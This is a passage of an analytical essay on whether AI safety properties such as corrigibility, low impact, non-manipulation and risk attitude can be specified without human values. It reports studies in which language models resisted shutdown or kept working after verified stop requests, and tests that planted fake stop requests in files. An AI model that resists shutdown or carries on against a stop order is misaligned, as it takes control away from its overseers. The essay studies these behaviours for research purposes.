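Another proposal keeps the possibly wrong goal but ranks it below safety objectives. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi uses five objectives, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower objective can't make up for a violation of a higher one.

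Suppose an agent loses at least 20 points for disobeying an order to stop, and everything lower in the list is worth at most 10 points in total. The agent will then obey the order however wrong its task reward is. An unlimited task reward would break this guarantee, because a mistaken reward function could give more than 20 points for disobeying. Fixed weights also let the agent take some risk of disobeying. With a 20-point penalty, an action that has a 10% chance of leading to disobedience loses 2 points on average, so the agent may take it for a task worth 3.

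Nayebi's guarantee therefore holds for a wide range of task goals, right or wrong, but it requires the safety objectives to be nearly right. He bounds the chance of a violation when the agent learns each objective with a small error. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate the safety objectives. Designers must also define "low impact" before they know which effects people care about, and this definition may be harder to write than one for obedience to an order.

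Companies have begun to write similar rankings into policy. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

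This ranking doesn't require Microsoft to know whether each task is worthwhile. But choosing it is still a value judgment, because it means accepting that models will sometimes abandon useful work because of a mistaken order. The ranking also specifies how models should behave without showing that training will make them behave that way.

### Making correction or shutdown the whole goal

In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms proposed that an AI's only goal be to keep certain people able to correct it and direct what it does. It would trim hedges because they had asked it to, and would have no goal of its own that a shutdown could frustrate. This avoids the conflict at the centre of Thornley's theorem, in which the agent has a goal it can achieve only by staying on.

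Harms also hoped that an imperfectly corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining faults. Christiano had earlier suggested something similar, and *The Veto Variable* describes a possible mechanism, in which training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown makes corrigibility stable. This seems plausible for small faults that the AI can recognise, but less so for a fault in its idea of correction. An AI that measured people's control by how often they gave it orders might keep asking them for instructions and treat their attempts to silence it as reducing their control.

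The proposal assumes that designers can specify whom the AI should obey and what it means for those people to be in control, which may be much easier than specifying all human values. It makes no assumption about which outcomes are good, so the AI would help those people pursue bad goals as readily as good ones.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an even simpler goal, pressing a shutdown button. Developers put the button beyond an inner barrier and surround the whole system with a stronger outer one. An AI that becomes able to cross the inner barrier should press the button and shut down before it can cross the outer one. Without the inner barrier, it could press the button immediately and do no work, like the system in Carey's example that received a large reward for shutting down.

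The paper outlines a proof that this would be safe, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must come after a weaker set that is enough to reach the button, so abilities can't jump too far. Developers must have anticipated every dangerous ability when they built the inner barrier. The AI must actually pursue the button and press it as soon as it can. And people must treat the shutdown as a warning instead of restarting the system and carrying on. The AI's goal contains no human values, but its developers still have to judge which abilities are dangerous.

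### How current models respond to a request to stop

Researchers can test whether a system allows shutdown without settling whether its values are right. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers instructed the models to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions about how to shut down eliminated the resistance in three leading models. At least some of the resistance seems to have come from conflicting instructions rather than a goal of survival.

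In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. They took records of AI systems doing programming work, inserted a request to stop at different points, and observed what a model did next. The model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the rate of failure to comply was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set.

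These rates are low for a single conversation but not for a large deployment. If a company ordered 10,000 agents to stop and 0.8% did not, 80 would carry on working. The models also sometimes continued after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the recorded developer sessions. In their stated reasons, the models often put the task first. One model, told to stop in a warning about its budget, replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

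Without the signature check, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the second set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. The right response to these was to continue. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed 96% of the genuine requests on these tasks without a signature check, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

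A model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so developers have to decide whose orders it should follow. They can enforce that decision without a theory of human values by requiring orders to be signed. But a signature can't show whether the signer understood the situation, or whether the AI had misled them about it.

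## Can harm, impact and manipulation be defined without the values?

Some researchers hope to make an AI system safe first and give it people's values later. The system would start with limited tasks and do them without manipulating people, harming them or changing much else. This works only if designers can define manipulation, harm and impact without first specifying those values.

### Explaining and manipulating

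Almost any AI has a reason to influence people. It may need them to do something, or its goal may include their state of mind, such as their happiness. A rule against manipulation would still have to allow explanation, but as Armstrong argued in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, both work by simplifying and selecting information. Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't separate the two, because even if it presents all the facts, it can mislead people by the order it puts them in.

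The remaining difference is that a good explanation improves the listener's understanding. Armstrong thought understanding was hard to measure, and that rewarding an AI for producing a particular state of mind comes close to rewarding manipulation. A commenter replied that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups see secular schooling as indoctrination, and that judging whether they are right requires values. His answer is stronger for some subjects than others. Testing long division doesn't require taking a side in a moral dispute, but testing whether someone understands the case for euthanasia might.

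Krueger pointed out that better understanding doesn't rule out manipulation. Suppose a woman is choosing between two savings plans. She expects plan A to earn 1 and plan B to earn 2, but they will earn 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, so she would choose B and earn 2/3. An adviser then shows her a lot of accurate evidence about B and none about A. She learns that B will earn 2/3, still expects 1 from A, switches to A and earns 1/2. Her beliefs are now closer to the truth, but she is 1/6 worse off. Krueger would call this manipulation if the adviser did it on purpose.

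The adviser could even say truthfully that the evidence looked worth having from her point of view. In Krueger's version, her uncertainty about each plan follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so she would expect to gain about 0.08 from learning B's true value, because B might turn out to be worse than A.

A better test is whether she would make the same choice if she knew everything the adviser knows. She would choose B, so an adviser who steers her to A fails the test. The adviser's designers don't need to know in advance what she values, only how to predict what she would choose. But an adviser that knows far more than she could take in has to select what to tell her, and it can't select well without knowing what matters to her. The test also fails when information changes what she wants, because her informed choice may then depend on what she heard first.

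Krueger also objected, more generally, that the failure of simple definitions doesn't show that no definition exists. He accepted that there might be none, that it might be too complex to understand, or that the word might cover several conflicting ideas. His logic is right, but a designer needs an actual definition.

Armstrong thought designers could still ban some extreme practices, and that an AI whose values were closer to people's would have less reason to manipulate them. A ban on threats, false deadlines and the questioning of exhausted people would need some moral judgment but far less than a full account of human values, though it wouldn't stop the adviser with the savings plans.

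### Worse off than what?

Harm is easier to write as a formula. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by

outcome − β × harm rate,

where the harm rate is how often the action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have, and β sets how heavily harm counts against a good average result. Someone has to choose the measure of the outcome, the reference action and β.

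Suppose a patient would live two more years without treatment, six with medicine and five with surgery. Surgery gives her three more years than no treatment, but one fewer than medicine. A doctor would normally compare surgery with medicine, because doctors owe their patients the best treatment available, but that is a moral judgment. If surgery would also leave her unable to walk, whether it harms her depends on whether the outcome includes quality of life as well as years lived.

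Doing nothing is not always a neutral reference for telling good effects from bad ones, though *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it that way. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Compared with that crash, any slightly less serious one would count as an improvement. They suggest that experts could design a safe reference policy for such tasks, but the experts would then have to decide what is safe.

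### Keeping other goals within reach

A measure of impact might avoid these choices by limiting all large changes, good or bad. The best-known proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from the observation that very different goals often depend on the same things (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019, *Conservative Agency*). Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with making any of its products, including the one the owner wants. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

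The designer gives the agent a main reward R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could collect of auxiliary reward *i* over time after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty is the total change in what the agent could achieve, as a share of what it could achieve after doing nothing. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

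Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel by a short route, permanently wedging a crate into a corner on the way, and 0.9 for taking a longer route that leaves the crate alone. It has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 (16 in total) if it does nothing. The short route changes these values to 4 and 5, a total change of 7, and the long route changes them to 9 and 6, a total change of 1. If λ is 1, the short route scores 1 − 7/16, or about 0.56, and the long route scores 0.9 − 1/16, or about 0.84, so the robot takes the long route. If λ is below about 0.27, it takes the short route.

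The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent that expects a shutdown could disable its off switch without a penalty, because staying on increases its ability to pursue almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary rewards drawn at random. In four of them, the agent had one thing to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without then putting it back to reduce its measured impact. An AUP agent with an accurate model of its world achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed in three, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making situations unreachable, failed in two. An AUP agent without a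 model still disabled its off switch. In the world with the crate, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing it into the corner.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible situations. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The researchers measured how much the agent disturbed green cells, although it earned no reward for sparing them. For AUP, they used a single auxiliary reward from a neural network that had learned to summarise the screen as one number.

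On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects on a second task and 37% on a third, where it also earned less reward. Little changed on those two tasks unless the agent acted, and an agent penalized for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP. On the first task, that agent usually earned no reward. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, which the researchers did not expect and could not fully explain.

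### Can low impact be neutral about values?

These experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants a value-neutral measure, since nobody told the agents which side effects to avoid. Armstrong thinks a fully general one is impossible. For any AI that does something useful and has a low impact by human standards, some utility function rates what it did as the worst possible outcome, and by that function's standards the impact is enormous.

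Turner replied that the same argument would prove that no AI can be friendly, since anything an AI does scores badly under some utility function. Designers choose the auxiliary goals and can leave that function out. He thought an extremely broad set would be enough, even one that included goals as odd as seeing many blue pixels. Power helps with nearly every goal, so gaining or losing a lot of it changes an agent's ability to achieve nearly all of them. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, designers need some of their values to decide which utility functions are reasonable.

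Turner is right that a contrived function doesn't defeat a measure that ignores it. But his explanation of why random goals work implies that the penalty mainly tracks the agent's power, which is only part of what people mean by impact. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. If a cleaning robot throws away a widow's letters from her husband, its ability to pursue other goals hardly changes. Another commenter described an AI that only observes but records people's sex lives. Turner thought AUP would penalise steps the AI took to observe people, but not its use of data it already received. He agreed that an agent with a small allowance for impact could still violate people's values.

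Victoria Krakovna worried that random goals in the real world would mostly concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Turner objected that AUP measures what an agent can achieve and doesn't score states of the world. Krakovna suspected that no useful measure could be truly value-neutral, but she didn't think neutrality mattered much in itself. An impact measure is worth having if it is easier to specify than human values as a whole.

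How much easier it is to define impact than to specify the values depends on the task. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If two reactions make the same amount of product, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other ten tonnes of oxygen, the AI chooses the one that releases poison. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, only makes the AI more likely to shut down the plant. The penalty has to reflect which waste is toxic. A designer could add auxiliary goals that depend on clean air and water, but would then be specifying part of the values.

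Choosing λ is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be so narrow that a single step skips it, taking the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust λ as the system runs to keep bad outcomes at a chosen rate. They also replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseers, so their method relies on people to define a bad outcome.

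Limiting an agent's power requires specifying few values, provided that doing nothing is safe, but limiting harm to people requires specifying many more, because the limit has to cover anything those people could lose.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A system could also try to help people without learning what they want, by giving them more influence over what happens. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by the mutual information between a person's action *a* and a later situation s⁺, given the current situation *s*:

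I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[log P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)].

This mutual information is high when different actions lead to different futures. Suppose a person in a hallway is equally likely to try either of two doors, and boxes block both. She stays in the hallway whichever door she tries, so her choice carries no information about where she ends up. If a robot clears both doors, her choice determines which room she enters, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The robot doesn't have to know which room she wants. It tries to maximise the sum of this mutual information over time, giving later steps less weight.

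Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough period, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the average reward people can earn. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, that every situation is reachable in the long run, and that people's rewards are spread uniformly over all possible situations. The last assumption is about values, though it looks neutral.

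Suppose the hallway has four blocked doors, which past visitors tried equally often, and the robot has time to clear either the kitchen door or the other three. Clearing the other three gives 2 bits of influence, while clearing the kitchen door gives about 0.8. Clearing the three would help three quarters of visitors if they were equally likely to want any of the four rooms, but few of them if most were hungry and wanted the kitchen.

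In the first experiment, an assistant moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

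| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the best score in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred the person's reward did no better than a random one in the second kitchen and much worse in the third, so the comparison doesn't show that empowerment beats a good method of learning the goal. Myers and colleagues did not test the assistants with real people. Overcooked also suits empowerment, because a cook with more control over the kitchen can usually make more dishes.

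People often want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their influence might discourage them from having one. It might also refuse to lock the drinks cabinet for someone who is trying to stop drinking. Its designers would have to say which losses of control people can choose for themselves, and when.

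Designers would also have to decide whose influence counts. The experiments involved one person. If two people share a thermostat, giving one of them the only remote control increases that person's influence and reduces the other's. Adding their influence together would treat each person's as equally important, even if one of them is ill and needs the room warm. Myers and colleagues warn that designers could empower only one person, or reverse the sign of the objective so that the system reduces an opponent's influence.

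Using empowerment as the objective thus means deciding who should have control, and over what, instead of describing what a person wants. That decision is easy when a wheelchair user wants a robot to clear paths around her own home, but in a workplace or a country it is a large part of politics.

### Some of the values or nearly all of them

In a later essay, Armstrong extended his argument from single concepts to safety as a whole. He considered Yudkowsky's test in which a very powerful AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without causing a disaster. Some researchers think that anyone who could build such an AI would have solved a general alignment problem and could add human values afterwards. Armstrong thinks the AI would already need those values to do the task safely.

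Armstrong argued that any powerful AI affects the world, and only people's values determine which effects are large. In his example, an AI copying a strawberry slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass, so an AI that measured impact by displaced mass might kill everyone to correct the orbits. If the AI had built tiny robots to make the copy, it would also have to decide who could use them afterwards. Armstrong concluded that learning human values is necessary for alignment, and he felt it was almost sufficient if the AI could extend those values sensibly to situations unlike any it had learned from.

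Rohin Shah agreed that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values but thought little followed from this. Even GPT-3, an early language model, contained a lot of information about values. Shah wanted an AI to do what a well-motivated person would do in its position, which requires some knowledge of values but not answers to every exotic philosophical question. Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, and either design would take the world into unknown territory. Shah said it should explain the options to the person it works for and ask, as a good personal assistant would.

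Another commenter described an assistant whose employer, Alice, tells it to help but never to do anything she would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. To the commenter, this seemed much easier than turning all her preferences into a utility function and maximising it. Armstrong doubted there was much difference, because even making tea safely involves trade-offs between many things that Alice cares about. The commenter replied that an AI could learn from videos what people generally find acceptable, and that designers could then tell it to stay within those limits without listing them.

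The commenter seems right that an assistant can leave hard choices to Alice without knowing how she would make them. But this works only if it is safe to wait for her decision, and the commenter accepted that such an AI shouldn't yet drive a car or run a power grid. The AI also mustn't search too hard for plans that look acceptable because, as with any proxy, it would find some that look acceptable but aren't.

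Wei Dai tested Shah's position with harder cases, including one in which a friend sends a user a new moral argument and the user's AI suspects that a hostile AI has compromised the friend. Shah said that the user's AI should explain its suspicion, make sure the user understands the risk, and let them decide whether to read the message. Dai objected that unless the AI can tell sincere philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, people who read such messages will be manipulated and people who don't will be cut off from moral discussion. Shah hoped that the AI could tell the difference, or at least present persuasive counterarguments. Dai pointed out that bad counterarguments can also persuade people.

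In another case, a user asks an AI to help them become more faithful to a religion or cause. Shah thought the AI could help, perhaps after a warning, because it wouldn't be terrible if a few people locked in bad values. Dai feared that many people would lock in bad values, since loyalty earns status within a group and members copy one another. Shah didn't expect most people to make their values impossible to change, partly because the views that earn status also change. Dai's other cases included threats and simulated copies of people, which also raise questions about how to make decisions.

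Shah said that his original claim was only about failures in which an AI doesn't know what people want, such as giving someone heroin because it predicts that they will then want more. He thought most of Dai's cases were of another kind. He also estimated, very roughly, that failures of alignment were 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. Dai estimated that they were one to five times as likely.

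Shah has the better argument about ordinary tasks. An assistant can ask Alice whether she prefers tea or coffee, and a mistake does little damage. For tasks like this, designers can leave out most values because a person can supply them when needed.

Dai's case about persuasion is a more serious problem for Shah, because the AI's questions can influence the answers. Shah considered an AI that could predict that a person's answer would depend on the order of its questions. He suggested that it ask how the person wants to be asked and, if that failed too, choose at random or take an average. This is reasonable if the person has no settled view and little is at stake. But the AI can also influence how the person wants to be asked, and a random choice between two moral outlooks could change someone's life. Designers who plan to rely on people's answers therefore have to decide in advance which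 kinds of influence make an answer no longer the person's own.

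## Can the attitude to risk be fixed before the values?

An AI system that acts for people has to take risks on their behalf, even when it knows what they want. Decision theory supplies rules for combining utilities with probabilities. Designers can choose the rule first and add the values later only if a person's attitude to risk is part of the rule rather than one of the values.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, each planning a dinner out. Both would enjoy a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one. The new restaurant doesn't take reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. The old one does, so a table there is certain. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the old one.

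Suppose dinner at the new restaurant is worth 10 to each of them, dinner at the old one 4, and no dinner 0. Trying the new restaurant has an expected utility of 5, so an assistant that maximises expected utility would send both of them there. This would suit Nate but not Kate, although they agree on every number the assistant used.

### Bets with the same average

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets, with wins and losses measured in utility. Bet A is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. Bet B is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Bet C has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5,499,999 and otherwise loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5, so a rule based only on the average treats them as equally good. Most people would not, because bet B brings an enormous loss half the time and bet C almost always loses.

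The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may care about features of a whole gamble, such as its worst possible outcome. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better, then

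REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + ... + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, and the bets are worth:

- Bet A: −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75
- Bet B: −1,000,001 + 0.25 × 2,000,011 ≈ −499,998
- Bet C: −1 + 0.000000000001 × 5,500,000 ≈ −1

With this r, the value of a gamble is what you would get on average by playing it twice and keeping the worse result. Kate's choice now makes sense, because trying the new restaurant is worth only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her.

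Because this formula accepts any utilities, designers could build it into a system before they had a utility function. They would still have to choose r, which needs to be different for Nate and Kate.

### What a utility function already contains

The orthodox reply is that Kate's numbers aren't her utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method derives utilities from a person's choices among gambles, as it did for the owner of the table-clearing robot. Suppose the new restaurant is again worth 10 and no dinner 0. Nate is indifferent between the old restaurant and a 40% chance of the new one, so the old one has a utility of 4 for him. Kate needs a 63% chance of the new one to give up the old restaurant, so the old one has a utility of 6.3 for her. An assistant that maximises expected utility now compares the gamble's expected utility of 5 with 6.3 and correctly books her the old restaurant.

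Utilities of this kind already include the person's attitude to risk. A researcher who assumes them can fix the rule in advance, but only because whoever specified the values measured how much risk the person will accept. A ranking of the dinners doesn't contain that information, and neither does a scale of how much each person would enjoy them, since Nate and Kate agree on that scale.

Confusing the two kinds of number leads to mistakes. Suppose Kate's chance of a table at the new restaurant rises to 70%. She should now go there, because its expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is 7 and the old restaurant's is 6.3. A designer who uses those utilities and also applies the cautious rule r(p) = p² counts her caution twice, gets 4.9 for the new restaurant, and sends her to the old one. A designer who averages her scores on a scale of enjoyment ignores her caution. The second mistake is easy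 to make with reward models, because the people who supply the training data usually judge finished answers, not gambles between answers.

### Choices that no utility function fits

The orthodox reply works for Kate because some utility function fits her choices. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that often defeats this approach:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
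| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let nothing have a utility of 0. Preferring the certain million then means that

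0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and the second preference means exactly the reverse. No utilities for the sums of money can produce both.

These preferences violate independence, one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues listed for a reward function, but Buchak's rule allows them. If $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2 and r(p) = p², the certain million scores higher than the alternative (1 against 0.9901), and the chance of $5 million scores higher than the chance of $1 million (0.02 against 0.0121).

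A review of *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. Buchak rejects the theory. Someone who redescribes the outcomes might say that regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million worse than simply getting nothing. That is probably true of some people, but a utility function that can distinguish outcomes by what the person might have had instead can fit almost any choices, so it predicts very little. Redescribing the outcomes this way also makes regret one of the values that someone has to specify.

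Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as strong evidence that the shape of a utility function can't fully explain plausible levels of caution. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and, however rich they are, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. They must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all, which is absurd.

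People's choices are not a perfect guide either. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were saving 200 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A utility function derived from these answers would depend on the wording, so someone has to decide which answers express what people value and which are mistakes.

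### Caution about each choice or about the total

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether caution is only a strategy for getting what a person values or is itself something the person values. They imagine a cautious saver whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings. The bet pays off and leaves her with slightly more than a safe investment would have. If caution is only her strategy for having enough money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also minds having her savings at risk, the bet was bad for her even though it made her richer. Her attitude to risk is then one of her values, and designers can't treat it as a separate matter while they leave the values open.

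If caution is only a strategy, designers have more freedom, but they still have to decide what counts as one choice. Someone who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² prefers a certain 3 to bet A, which is worth 1.75 to her. But she values 100 independent plays of bet A, taken as a package, at about 419, and 100 certain payments of 3 at only 300. An assistant will therefore turn down every bet if it applies her caution to each one, but take them all if it applies her caution to the total. Savers face the same conflict when they are cautious about both each investment and their total at retirement. The right choice depends on whether they care more about avoiding losses along the way or about the final sum.

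Designers could instead set a cautious default. Buchak argues that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour matching users to ready-made risk profiles within limits that developers set, partly because different ways of measuring a person's attitude give inconsistent results. Both are sensible ways to start before a system knows its user. But which attitudes are reasonable depends on what people could lose by being cautious. A saver may lose some interest by avoiding a risky investment, but a patient who avoids a risky operation may lose her only chance of survival.

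### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Expected utility can also go wrong when utilities have no upper limit. For the owner of the table-clearing robot, no outcome is worth more than 10, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome adds at most 0.00000001 to an action's expected utility. But if the goal is to create as many good lives as possible, and every life counts equally, a large enough payoff can make any chance, however small, matter.

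*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. He points out that whether the gamble comes out better depends on the theory of value as well as the decision rule. Designers therefore can't tell whether maximising expected utility avoids fanaticism until they know whether the values set a limit on how good an outcome can be.

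Some gambles don't even have a finite average. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes *n* tosses. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞.

Every possible prize is finite, so a player who maximises expected utility would trade any prize she won for another turn. A version of the game that always pays one extra unit is clearly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so maximising expected utility can't rank it higher. If the player instead wins 2ⁿ when *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ when it is even, her expected utility is the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which does not converge.

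Avoiding fanaticism also creates problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. A theory of how to value gambles must either recommend long shots like this, allow someone to refuse a vastly larger payoff because of a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity.

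Buchak's rule doesn't prevent fanaticism. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so the payoff only has to be more than a trillion times as good as the certain benefit for the agent to choose the gamble. An upper limit on utility does prevent fanaticism, but it has strange results near the limit. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life are almost as good as any outcome can be. To avoid the risk of one extra second of misery, an agent may then prefer a coin toss between 10 billion happy years and an hour of misery to a toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and a second of misery.

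Wilkinson thinks intuitions against fanaticism deserve little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the objections to fanaticism grow stronger with reflection. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes an intermediate view. He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

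If Tarsney is right, decision theory alone can't tell designers whether to limit the utilities or where to put the limit. A limit is harmless when the goal is clearing tables, but when the goal is saving lives, it implies the moral claim that after some number of lives, saving more hardly matters.

Leaving the AI uncertain about its values doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an agent gives a 99.9% probability to a utility function that runs from 0 to 10 and a 0.1% probability to one that counts good lives without limit. If it averages the two by probability, a one-in-a-million chance of creating more than 10 billion lives outweighs even the best outcome under the first function. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens whenever an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, follows its candidate theories whenever they all agree, and gives some probability to a theory that puts no upper limit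 on value. They suggest this may be a reason not to treat uncertainty about values this way. Designers who do treat it this way have to check that every candidate has an upper limit before the agent starts learning which is right.

### When there is no single number to maximise

Maximising expected utility also requires a complete ranking. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses preferences with gaps, like those of the person who couldn't rank two countries even when one came with an extra $100. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on similar gaps. Expected utility is undefined for such preferences, so an agent with them needs another rule.

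Hare's puzzle of "opaque sweetening", which Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, sets out, shows how hard it is to choose one. A woman has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and an extra $20 with either one doesn't change that. A coin toss has decided which holiday voucher is in which of two closed boxes, and the larger box also contains $20:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
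| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Each box gives her a 50% chance of each holiday, and the larger one adds $20, so it seems she should take the larger one. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and she has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing, and again she has no preference. She already knows that she doesn't prefer the contents of the larger box, so it is hard to see why she must take it.

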